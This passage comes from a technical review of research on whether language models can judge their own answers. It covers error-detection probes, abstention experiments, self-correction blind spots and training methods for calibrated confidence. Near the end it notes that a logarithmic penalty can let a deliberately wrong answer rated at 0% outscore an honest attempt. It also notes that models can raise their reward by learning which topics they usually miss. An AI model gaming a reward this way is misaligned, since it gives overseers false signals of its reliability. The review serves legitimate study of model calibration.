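The post-answer token therefore holds enough information to recover most of Gemma's error detection. Probes could also predict the verdict from the token after it, but restoring that token had no effect.

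However, Gemma does not need the post-answer token, since ablating it alone changed d′ by no more than 0.06 at any layer. Ablating the last token of the answer lowered d′ substantially in the early and middle layers, and ablating both tokens lowered it further. At layer 27, d′ was 0.82 with only the last answer token ablated and 0.31 with both ablated. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the two tokens carry the same evaluative signal. But the last answer token also carries the answer itself, so the drop in d′ from ablating it doesn't show whether Gemma lost the evaluative signal or the answer.

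The same corruption reduced Qwen's d′ only from 1.44 to 0.83, so more than half of its apparent error detection remained without any access to the answer. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to Qwen still being able to judge how difficult the question was. This explanation works much less well for Gemma, because its d′ fell almost to zero.

### Recall and recognition

Kumaran and colleagues use their comparison with recall and recognition to explain how a model could reject the answer it scored highest. They draw on Meng and colleagues, who traced factual answers to particular layers where the subject of a question acts as a key that retrieves a stored association. On this account, log-probability reflects how strongly the model retrieved the association, and a model can retrieve a false association very strongly.

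Suppose a model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. The model may have retrieved "Sydney" because the city and the country often appear together. Once "Sydney" is in the text, the model can also use it as a key to retrieve the fact that Sydney is the capital of New South Wales. That fact is evidence against the answer, but it doesn't identify Canberra as the correct one. The analogy fits the finding that Gemma corrected only about a third of the wrong answers it changed.

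Kumaran and colleagues conclude that language models "spontaneously implement a second-order confidence architecture". In their July study of the answer-score gap, they say more cautiously that models may construct a second-stage evaluation.

The recall analogy supports the post-decisional model just as well. The information that the language model retrieves about Sydney after choosing it is new evidence, which is what X_new stands for. Recognition would work the same way if someone else had suggested Sydney. Under the second-order model, the language model also treats the fact that it chose Sydney as evidence about whether Sydney is right.

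The verification step also used a new run with a new prompt, so Gemma had only the text of the question and answer, not the activations that produced the answer. The experiment therefore shows that Gemma can recognise some errors when it reads them back, not that it detects them while answering. According to Fleming and Daw, raters gain most from treating an action as a clue when they have lost access to the original evidence, but that doesn't show that Gemma uses its answer this way.

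### Does the model treat its own answer as evidence?

Kumaran and colleagues also had Gemma check wrong answers it had not given. For each of 1,929 questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote three wrong answers: a plausible one, a related but clearly wrong one, and an unrelated one. The prompt called every answer "The candidate's answer", even when it was Gemma's own. In the table, a criterion of 0 means no bias, and a negative value means a bias towards approval.

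| Answer shown to Gemma | Wrong answers approved | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 59% | 1.78 | −1.14 |
| Plausible | 31% | 2.57 | −0.78 |
| Related but clearly wrong | 11% | 3.07 | −0.33 |
| Unrelated | 2% | 5.08 | −0.14 |

Gemma can clearly evaluate answers it did not choose, so the evaluation doesn't depend on knowing which answer it chose. It approved its own errors about twice as often as the plausible alternatives. A better explanation than bias towards its own answers is that the gaps in knowledge that led to an error also make it hard to recognise, since nothing in the prompt identified these answers as Gemma's. Gemma's own errors also came only from questions it had got wrong, while the other wrong answers covered all the questions, most of which it could answer. A fairer comparison would use only the questions Gemma had answered wrongly.

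Gemma approved 68% of its errors when they were labeled "Your answer" and 59% when they had the neutral label. The label may have caused the difference, but the two figures come from different sets of questions.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested the effect of a model's own answer more directly. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then received a second prompt that either showed its original answer or replaced it with "xx". Some of these prompts also contained advice from an imaginary second model. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, measured from calibrated output scores.

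In a task where Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, the researchers replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed that answer 74.5% of the time, so it was not simply copying. The effect of seeing the original answer also depended on whose answer it was. When the prompt credited it to another language model of similar size, Gemma switched answers about equally often whether the original was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%).

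The post-decisional model can't easily explain this, because seeing the answer provided no new evidence about the city. But a rational second-order rater wouldn't behave this way either. When the answer was hidden and there was no advice, Gemma's confidence on the second attempt was almost exactly what it should have been, so it could already recover the relevant evidence from the question. Seeing its own answer made Gemma overconfident by 0.21, even though the answer added no information. Gemma also ignored an answer from a similar model, which should have been at least as informative as its own. The researchers link their result to second-order theories, but they also attribute it to a drive for self-consistency, which fits the pattern better.

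Labels have a similar effect when models act as judges. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that judges scored identical material 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when it was labeled as their own. The material's actual source made almost no difference.

To decide between the explanations, experimenters could show a model the same question and answer and vary only what the prompt says about where the answer came from. In one of Fleming and Daw's simulations, a rater with perfectly balanced evidence was about 70% confident in the chosen action, because the rater knew how reliable the actor usually was. Suppose, then, that a language model is evenly split between two options:

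- The post-decisional model predicts 50% confidence in the displayed answer, whoever chose it.
- A rational second-order rater would be 70% confident if it believed that the chooser was right on 70% of such questions, and 50% confident if it believed that a coin toss had produced the answer.
- A drive for self-consistency would raise confidence in any answer labelled as the model's own, even one that a coin toss had produced.

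The latitude study measured only output scores, so it can't show whether the label changes the signal behind error detection. The experimenters should also read the post-answer activations.

### When self-correction fails

Gemma's improvement of 3.7 percentage points contrasts with many negative results. The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* found that self-correction works when reliable external feedback is available, and cited several studies in which models could not correct or even detect their own mistakes. Kumaran and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which asking models "are you sure, think again" made them less accurate.

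Gemma's strong bias towards approval made it miss most of its errors but also protected its right answers, which helps reconcile the results. Gemma started with 75.5% of its answers right. If a more insistent prompt had made it replace just 5% of those with wrong ones, it would have lost 3.8 points, enough to cancel the whole gain.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models fail to correct errors because they lack the knowledge or because they don't use it. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and compared how often the model went on to reach the right answer:

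blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model recovered from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply, its blind spot, the relative drop between the two rates, would be 65%. The average blind spot across 14 open models that don't write out long reasoning was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often have corrected the error but did not begin to do so on their own. Tsui found that typical training examples for models without long reasoning contain almost no phrases that signal a correction, whereas those for reasoning models contain dozens.

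A model that continues its own reply hasn't been asked to check it, so the blind spot concerns spontaneous correction rather than the ability to judge an answer. Every item also contained an error, so the results can't show whether a word like "Wait" makes models revise right answers too. Testing that would require items with right answers, which are also needed to calculate d′. Tsui also notes that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

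Tsui had inserted most of the errors in this test, some as simple as 1 + 1 = 3. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This matches Gemma's results with the candidate answers, where its own errors were the hardest to detect. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends reviewing a model's work in a fresh session to avoid the blind spot. That may help with errors the model has the knowledge to catch, but these low rates suggest that many of a model's own errors would remain.

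### Checking digits instead of the sum

A model can also detect errors by a method that depends little on whether the answer is true. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters short word problems that involved adding two single-digit numbers. Each problem came with a worked solution, and the researchers asked the models whether it was valid. An invalid solution might state that 5 + 8 = 16 but correctly conclude that Jane has 13 apples, or it might give the right sum and the wrong conclusion.

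The models detected many of these errors, but mostly by comparing the digits of the sum with those of the conclusion. Bertolazzi and colleagues traced this to "consistency heads", attention components in the lower and middle layers that respond when the two numbers match. When the same wrong number appeared in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", the smallest general-purpose model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, correctly classified only 12.4% of the test pairs, each made up of a faulty solution and a sound one. When the researchers copied in the activations of just six consistency heads from a run where the numbers differed, the model detected far more of the errors.

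All four models could work out the correct sum every time, but they computed it in higher layers, after the middle layers had already compared the digits. Bertolazzi and colleagues took the activations from layer 22 of Qwen at the first digit of the stated sum and added them to layer 1 at the next digit, which made the correct result available for the comparison. Accuracy on the repeated errors improved by around 81%.

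The digit check is an agreement signal, and it has the weakness Koriat found in people, that a consistent mistake looks like a correct answer. It also requires no self-assessment, since the researchers had written the solutions and the models only compared numbers on the page. The experiment covered small models and very easy sums, so larger models may check arithmetic differently. The experiment shows that a model can detect errors without using the right answer in the check, even when the model contains that answer.

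## Behavioural experiments: acting on confidence, and comparing models

A model may be able to judge its answers when asked but not act on that judgement. Researchers can't ask an animal to rate its confidence, so they infer it from the animal's choices, such as whether it takes a safe option. They can give language models similar choices.

### Declining to answer

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two other models 1,000 multiple-choice questions about obscure facts. The experiment had four phases:

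1. The models chose among four answers and could not decline. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen answer, calibrated on separate questions, and asked in a new prompt for a stated confidence.
2. The same questions came with a fifth option, which was to abstain.
3. The researchers steered Gemma's activations towards high or low confidence.
4. The prompt told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold.

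Because the confidence measures came from the first phase, the option to abstain couldn't have influenced them.

GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions in the second phase. For a question of average difficulty, its behaviour roughly followed

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp((C − 0.77) / 0.20))

where C is calibrated confidence. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 77%. By this formula, it would abstain 27% of the time at 97% confidence and 73% of the time at 57%. The 0.20 sets how gradual the change is, and a smaller number would give a sharper cut-off.

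Confidence had about ten times as large an effect on abstention as the alternatives the researchers tested, which were the difficulty of the question, how closely Wikipedia articles matched it, and features of its wording and topic. The last two were measured crudely, which biases the comparison towards confidence. The Wikipedia search failed for 32% of the questions, and the wording features captured only 23% of the variation they were meant to summarise. Even confidence predicted abstention only modestly (a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

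Abstaining also raised GPT-4o's accuracy only slightly, from 63.7% on all the questions to 69.1% on those it answered. Assuming it would have given the same answers as in the first phase, it withheld about 63% of its wrong answers but also 53% of its right ones.

In the fourth phase, GPT-4o responded to both its confidence and the instructed threshold, but not in the way the prompt asked. The threshold at which it abstained half the time was

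T = 1.80C − 97.6

with both quantities in percentage points. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o should have answered under any threshold up to 80%, but it was already abstaining half the time at a threshold of 46%. Gemma hardly abstained at all under the original prompt. The researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%, so this kind of control depends heavily on the wording.

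### Steering towards an answer

The third phase is the most direct test of whether confidence causes abstention. The researchers took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly: 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and 25 on which it had only a slight preference for its answer. They used the difference in average activations between the two groups as the steering direction. On 500 new questions, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

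A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate quantity, attributed 67.1% of this change to a shift in probability between abstaining and the real answers. It attributed another 26.2% to a change in the rule that links confidence to abstention. But the program always took Gemma's most probable option, so Gemma abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every answer. The shift in probability is therefore almost the decision itself, and we should expect steering to work through it.

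The direction may also encode Gemma's willingness to answer more than its confidence in the answer, since the researchers derived it from how close Gemma was to abstaining. The accuracy figures fit this reading. Gemma answered nearly three times as many questions under the strongest high-confidence steering as under the strongest low-confidence steering, but its accuracy on them was only slightly lower (53.7% against 59.2%), so the questions it declined were not much harder for it than the rest.

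Stated confidence predicted abstention in all four models even after the researchers accounted for calibrated confidence, although it was worse than calibrated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues consider this consistent with a second-order evaluation that contributes to the decision. However, they found no sign that Gemma used hidden knowledge of which answers were correct. Its activations just before answering predicted correctness no better than calibrated confidence did, and the extra information they carried about correctness didn't help predict abstention.

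### Delegating to a teammate

A model could learn from its training text that certain questions call for "I don't know". Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, designed two games that make such learned responses less useful. The Delegate Game shows a model how a fictional teammate did on an earlier set of questions. The model then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, with the goal of getting as many right as possible for the team. A model that can detect its own confidence should answer the questions it finds easy and delegate the others.

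Ackerman tested 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025 on scientific and factual questions they had already answered outside the game. He measured the correlation between getting a question right and choosing to answer it, controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and question length. Many models showed a positive correlation, and newer models tended to do better, but the highest correlation was only 0.3. Because a right answer is a noisy sign of confidence, Ackerman also used the entropy of the original answer probabilities for some models. The strongest correlation with this measure was nearly 0.5, which corresponds to about a quarter of the remaining variation in decisions.

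Visible signs of difficulty often influenced the models as much as their own uncertainty did, and sometimes misled them. Several models passed on questions that asked for a number, even though they were better than average at these. Some were reluctant to delegate at all, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved a team score higher than both its own score and its teammate's, by 5.4 points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

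### Avoiding an answer the model can't see

In the Second Chance Game, the model sees a question it has already answered and a message that its answer was wrong, but not the answer itself. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have said and choose something else. Answers can also change just because the prompt is different, so Ackerman compared the results with a neutral version in which the message claimed that the answer had been lost:

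score = (change rate in the game − change rate in the neutral version) / (100% − change rate in the neutral version)

A model that changed 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game would score 0.5, which is about what the best models scored.

A model could also raise its score without predicting its own answer, by guessing at random, picking something implausible or making its choices noisier. Ackerman checked for signs of each. Random guessing would leave accuracy at chance on questions the model had originally got wrong, and implausible picks would rarely match its original second choice. Extra noise would raise the entropy of its answers. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini improved on both multiple-choice question sets in a way none of these strategies could explain.

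If most models would give the same answer to a question, a model could also succeed by avoiding that answer, without knowing anything specific to itself. Telling it that a different model's answer was wrong would be a useful comparison.

Models were more likely to change their answers when they had been uncertain at first. Ackerman notes that this is the opposite of what self-prediction should produce, because greater certainty about the original answer should make it easier to identify and avoid. A simpler explanation is that uncertain answers are easier to change. The latitude study from the previous section, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, also found that models changed their answers more often when initial confidence was low. It has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence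 in LLMs*. Seeing its own answer makes a model overconfident and criticism makes it underconfident, so the same initial confidence can lead to different behaviour depending on what else is in the prompt.

### Confidence or commitment?

If stated confidence influences behaviour but is a poor guide to correctness, it may not be an estimate of correctness at all. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran had models answer questions and rate their confidence. A later prompt asked whether to commit to the answer, which would show it to a fictitious user, or replace it with "I don't know". The models didn't know about this choice when they gave their ratings. For each confidence measure, Kumaran calculated

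gap = AUROC for commit or abstain − AUROC for right or wrong

Four models that answered without written reasoning rated their confidence on two question sets. The gap for stated confidence was between 0.05 and 0.26 in all eight combinations of model and question set. The gap for calibrated log-probability was usually close to zero. In tests on reasoning models, the gap for stated confidence was also positive in 15 of 16 cases.

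The gap by itself doesn't show that ratings measure something other than correctness. Suppose a model gives perfectly calibrated ratings and commits to every answer it rates above 50%. The ratings predict its decisions with an AUROC of 1, but they can't predict correctness perfectly because 40% of the answers rated at 60% are wrong.

Kumaran tried to exclude this explanation with his residual analysis. As described in the section on interventions, he removed from stated confidence what log-probability could predict, and the remainder was linked to commitment but not to correctness. When he instead removed from log-probability what stated confidence could predict, the remainder predicted both correctness (median AUROC 0.69) and commitment (0.63). He concluded that log-probability reflects evidence for the answer, while stated confidence has an extra component tied to commitment.

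This conclusion goes further than the analysis allows. Suppose two answers each have a 60% chance of being right, and log-probability reflects this, but the model mistakenly rates one at 80% and the other at 40%. It then commits to the first and withholds the second. The remainders, +20 and −20 points, predict its decisions perfectly but don't predict correctness, even though both ratings were estimates of correctness. The analysis therefore can't distinguish a consistent error in estimating correctness from a separate commitment signal. Kumaran accepts that an inaccurate estimate of correctness can still count as confidence.

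Varying the consequences of errors could distinguish between the two explanations. If a wrong answer has more serious consequences, a model should be less ready to commit to an answer, but its estimate of whether the answer is correct should stay the same. Servajean and Servajean have shown that GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium choose an answer less readily when the prompt attaches a high risk to doing so. An experimenter could use similar prompts and check whether the models' stated confidence changes too.

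### Correctness and commitment in the activations

Kumaran compared two probes at the post-answer token in Gemma 4 31B, one predicting whether the answer was correct and the other whether Gemma would later withhold it. Their directions were nearly perpendicular (cosine −0.01), but as with Miao and Ungar's probes, this is weak evidence that they measure different things. The decision probe's scores are more informative. They formed two clusters, and the smaller contained 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% that Gemma later withheld. Training a probe to separate two groups tends to push their scores apart, so the division may be less sharp than it looks.

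Kumaran also took the steering direction for stated confidence and removed the part it shared with the direction for log-probability. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence along the remaining direction made it abstain more often. He steered at the end of the prompt that asked for the decision, so the result shows that this direction can influence abstention, but not that the decision normally depends on the post-answer token.

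These findings change how we should interpret the earlier experiments. Steering and swapping activations at the post-answer token showed part of how Gemma produces its ratings, but if the ratings mostly reflect readiness to commit, those experiments did not find a reliable internal check on truth. Kumaran and colleagues had suggested that the independent effect of stated confidence on abstention might reflect an ability to detect errors, but Kumaran's residual analysis makes this less likely. The verification experiments are less affected, because Gemma's yes-or-no verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

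### How much information do the ratings use?

Meta-d′ is another way to judge confidence ratings. It compares how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones against how well the model does the task. Servajean and Servajean applied it to genuine two-choice tasks, in which models had to say whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether a sentence was missing a "the".

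The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ was between 0.5 and 1 for all three models on every task, so the ratings left out some of the information behind the choices. A ratio below 1 neither supports nor excludes a separate evaluation. GPT-5's ratio was 0.16 higher than DeepSeek's on sentiment and 0.21 higher on speech and writing, but the comparison on the missing-word task was inconclusive.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, reported ratios from 0.62 for Qwen3-30B to 0.92 for GPT-5.2 on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. These ratios don't mean the same thing as ratios from tasks with two fixed options. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, explains that without two such options, if researchers calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from how confidence relates to correctness, the ratio no longer compares confidence with the evidence behind a choice. Dai and Wang's definitions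 have this problem because both quantities measure how often right and wrong answers receive ratings above some cut-off, so the ratio mainly compares one cut-off with another.

Their simpler findings don't depend on the ratio. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common ratings accounted for 78% to 92% of all its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on only 79% of those. Ratings this coarse can't distinguish between most of the answers, however much information the model's activations contain.

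Cacioli instead uses a version of Dayan's information measure:

efficiency = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and I is how much of that uncertainty the confidence signal removes. For the three invented signals in the first section, the efficiency is 1 for signal A, 0 for signal B and about 0.13 for signal C. Cacioli measured the efficiency of log-probabilities from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found values between 0.15 and 0.30 on trivia. Gemma-2 was the most accurate of the four but had the least informative log-probabilities.

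Two earlier versions of the paper reported that more accurate models always had less informative confidence. This pattern disappeared when Cacioli found that the automatic marking had counted 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's as wrong, mostly because it rejected correct answers inside longer sentences. The same error can occur in any confidence study that marks open answers automatically, and it can change which model's confidence appears most informative.

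### Do models know about themselves or about the question?

Even an informative rating may only reflect that a question would be hard for any model. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested 20 models on six sets of questions, covering facts, general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Their method has four main steps:

1. Ask every model whether it could answer each question, yes or no, and separately have it try.
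2. Estimate how similar each pair of models is in its underlying confidence, allowing for the fact that some models say yes more readily than others.
3. Check whether one shared ranking of the questions, from easy to hard, explains most of the similarities.
4. Build a second ranking from which questions the models got right, and compare the two.

The second step matters because two models can rank the questions the same way and still give different answers if their cut-offs differ. For example, if one model answers yes to 30% of the questions and another answers yes to 80%, including all of that 30%, they disagree on half the questions but could be using the same ranking.

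On the factual questions, one shared ranking accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence, and another for about 68% of the variation in performance. The two rankings correlated at 0.59. Moran and Whiting then kept only the questions that 10% to 90% of models got right and 10% to 90% said they could answer.

| Questions | Correlation, all questions | Correlation, disputed questions |
|---|---|---|
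| Facts (SQuAD) | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Law (LegalBench) | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Competition mathematics (Omni-MATH) | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Scientific programming (SciCode) | 0.28 | 0.15 |

So the models' shared sense of difficulty mostly identifies questions that nearly all or almost none of them can answer. Some of the drop would happen anyway, because removing the easiest and hardest questions narrows the range of difficulty, which weakens almost any correlation. The mathematics and programming results are less certain because the statistical assumptions behind the rankings did not hold well there.

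The table compares shared rankings, so it can't show whether an individual model can identify its own strengths. To test that, Moran and Whiting compared pairs of models. If one reports that it can answer a question and the other reports that it can't, then when only one of them answers correctly, it should usually be the first. They measured this with a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, which averaged just 0.037 on the factual questions and disappeared among pairs with similar overall accuracy. If the stronger model in a pair is also more confident overall, the correlation will be positive even if that model can't identify which particular questions it can answer.

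The apparent exception in mathematics, an average of 0.072 that persisted among equally accurate models, came from pairs in which only one model was trained to reason. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it before replying. Moran and Whiting don't count this as metacognition, which they define as judging an ability without exercising it. A user who only wants to know whether to trust the answer might still find these replies useful.

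### What yes-or-no answers miss

The best objection to this study is that a yes-or-no answer discards most of the information in a confidence signal. If one model is 95% sure it can answer a question and another is 60% sure, both will say yes. If the first is then right and the second wrong, the difference in their confidence was informative, but the pairwise test doesn't record it. Moran and Whiting acknowledge that a single answer under greedy decoding can hide a very slight preference.

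For each question set, they partly addressed this by asking one or two models the same yes-or-no question 20 times and using the share of yeses as a graded rating. In six of seven tests, the average judgement of all the models predicted a model's success better than its own graded rating did. For GPT-4o on mathematics, the AUROC was 0.74 for the average and 0.63 for its own rating. But an average over many models has less random error than any single model's rating, so it could predict better even if each model had some private knowledge. Comparing a model's rating with one other model's would be fairer.

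The models' written reasoning about whether they could answer also contained information that their ratings didn't reflect. A simple classifier beat the graded ratings on law, mathematics and general knowledge by counting features of the question and this reasoning, including words such as "maybe" and "guess". The researchers trained it on marked answers, which the models didn't have.

The models were also questioned either before they tried to answer, or afterwards about whether they could have answered with less information. Neither method tests whether a model can judge a particular answer it has just given, and most of the evidence for a separate evaluation comes from tests of that ability.

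### Can one model predict another just as well?

A more sensitive test uses activations instead of written judgements. On factual questions where two models differed, Ashuach and colleagues found a 5% advantage for a model's own activations, measured as a share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC. The absolute gain is small. When the comparison included a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, the significant gains on these questions were 0.015 to 0.034, averaged over layers.

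The advantage was near zero in the earliest layers and became consistent about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the model. This fits the earlier suggestion that the advantage comes from memory. It also suggests a way to reconcile this study with Moran and Whiting's, which is that models may contain a little information about gaps in their own knowledge that a yes-or-no report is too coarse to express.

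*Generalized Correctness Models* found that past results mattered more than self-knowledge for predicting whether a model would answer correctly. A copy of Qwen3-8B trained on the past results of eight models predicted each model's success better than a copy trained on that model's results alone, by an average of 2.2 percentage points. The benefit from other models' results suggests that the models shared many of their failures.

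Tests of other kinds of self-knowledge have mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's response. After training, each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. This is evidence against privileged access, meaning information about a model's internal state that only that model can use. Ashuach and colleagues cite an earlier study by Binder and colleagues in which models trained on their own behaviour predicted it better than other models could, though often only in simple settings.

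*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers show an advantage from self-knowledge. The researchers replaced a model's explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. In every family tested, the model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour. Access to the original reasoning might explain some of this, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning first.

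However, a model could have this advantage without observing its own internal state. It approaches related questions in similar ways, so an explanation in its own style may predict its later answers even if it doesn't describe how it reached the first one. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tests whether models can tell how much randomness went into a sentence. It compares a model's report on a sentence it has just written with judgments of the same sentence by a fresh copy of that model and by a different model. The same comparison could be made for ratings of confidence in an answer. If the fresh copy did as well as the original, any advantage over the other model would come from having the same knowledge and habits, not from access to the run that produced the answer.

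## Trials of more reliable self-assessment

If a model answers "Sydney" all ten times it is asked for the capital of Australia, a rating of its consistency should be close to 100%, but a rating of its chance of being right should be close to 0%. Researchers have trained models to give each kind of rating, and the results are easy to confuse because models tend to be more consistent when they are right.

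| Training target | What the researchers need | Rating it teaches for "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the model's sampled answers that are right | Samples and an answer key | Close to 0% |
| Agreement among the sampled answers | Samples only | Close to 100% |
| Reward for ratings that match the outcome | An answer key | Close to 0% |
| Estimate from a probe on later activations | Activations, and an answer key to train the probe | Depends on whether the probe detects the error |

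### Learning from ten samples

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that had rated its confidence in almost every answer near 100%. Cacioli sampled ten of the model's answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set a target confidence rating based on how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then trained the model to give its most frequent answer followed by that rating.

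Cacioli had preregistered the experiment, committing to the method and the criteria for success before collecting the evaluation data. The plan excluded questions on which the model's most frequent answer was wrong, so that training wouldn't teach it falsehoods. Training on the remaining 1,107 questions lowered the AUROC of the model's ratings on 1,000 new questions from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The target was 95% for 963 of the training questions, so the model could do well in training by always saying 95%.

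When Cacioli repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled ratings reached only 0.501, so practice with the format can't explain the gain. The preregistered plan did not include this second attempt, which Cacioli calls exploratory.

The retrained model rated almost every answer either 5% or 95%. Answers rated 5% were right 22% of the time, and those rated 95% were right 77% of the time. Relabelling the ratings as 22% and 77% would fix the calibration, as with signal A in the first section, but the model's accuracy would still be 7.5 points lower than before training. Learning from wrong answers is probably not the main cause of this drop, since accuracy fell by about as much when the training excluded them.

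Cacioli describes the method as distilling self-consistency and compares the trained ratings' AUROC of 0.774 with 0.999 for the ten samples. However, the samples are scored by counting right answers, which requires an answer key. Ten wrong answers of "Sydney" are perfectly consistent but produce a target of 5%. The 0.999 therefore mainly shows that a model that is right ten times out of ten will almost always be right again, which doesn't help a user who doesn't know the answer. Signals from a single run are a fairer comparison. The trained ratings did better than the entropy of the first answer token (0.701) but worse than a probe on the middle layer (0.837).

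The target is also set for each question rather than for each answer, so the model may have learned only which questions look hard. Cacioli accepts that the model may have picked up surface features of the questions it always gets right or wrong. Training a different model on Gemma's targets would show whether the ratings require any access to Gemma's state.

Cacioli also tested the model on multiple-choice questions, which it had not been trained on. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, and AUROC from 0.535 to 0.616. The control model's accuracy was 56.1%, but this figure can only cover the 66 of its 498 answers that the marking program could read. The original and retrained models also wrote their answers in different formats, which required different marking programs, so the gain in accuracy may have little to do with self-assessment.

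### Richer and later targets

If four of a model's ten answers to a question are right, the other six could all be "Sydney" or could name six different cities. A count of right answers doesn't distinguish these cases. In *From Sampling to Cognition*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) therefore train models to state a confidence that also reflects how varied the wrong answers are and how often the model declines to answer. They want to distinguish confusion from a persistent false belief. They report that this training improved calibration on six sets of factual questions without making the models worse at answering. But a rating that combines the chance of being right with the type of error is harder for a user to interpret as a probability.

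Kale trained a predictor that reads activations before the answer to match a probe that reads them afterwards (see the section on probes). This lets a program decide to look something up before the model starts answering. But the predictor also learns the probe's mistakes. If the probe gives the incorrect answer "Sydney" a 90% chance of being right, the predictor learns to give it 90% too. Both estimates come from programs that read the model's activations, so the model's own ratings don't change.

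### Rewarding accurate ratings

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, and training makes the behaviour that earned the most reward more likely. Reasoning models commonly get a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence they state. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several rewards and finds that this right-or-wrong reward produces the most overconfident models. Rewards that included a Brier score, the squared difference between confidence and outcome, produced well-calibrated models.

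Damani and colleagues proposed subtracting the Brier score from the usual reward:

R = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q equals p. At that point it is

p − p(1 − p) = p²

A model with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.49 on average if it reports 70% confidence, but only 0.40 if it reports 100%. When the reported confidence matches the chance of being right, p, the average score is p², so more accurate answers also raise the score.

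*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a logarithmic penalty also favours honest ratings but, because it has no upper limit, can make deliberate errors score better than honest attempts. A model with a 30% chance of being right would average 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 if it rated its answer at 30%, but would score 0 if it gave a deliberately wrong answer and rated it at 0%. Under the Brier penalty, the honest attempt would average 0.09 and the deliberate error would still score 0.

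*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward but also uses the confidence a model states about its reasoning. All these methods need questions with known answers. They also reward an accurate confidence rating however the model arrives at it, so a model can increase its reward just by learning which topics it usually gets wrong.

### Metacognitive feedback

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, chose consistency as their main target. They call a rating faithful if it matches the model's own sample agreement, whether or not the answer is true. Their training works as follows:

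1. The model writes several replies to a question and rates its confidence in each sentence.
2. The researchers estimate the model's sample agreement for each sentence.
3. They calculate F, the share of sentences in a reply whose rating is close enough to the agreement.
4. The model predicts F for its own reply.
5. If the reply's faithfulness reward is above the average for the group, training multiplies the difference by 1 + Z, where Z = 1 − (predicted F − F)².

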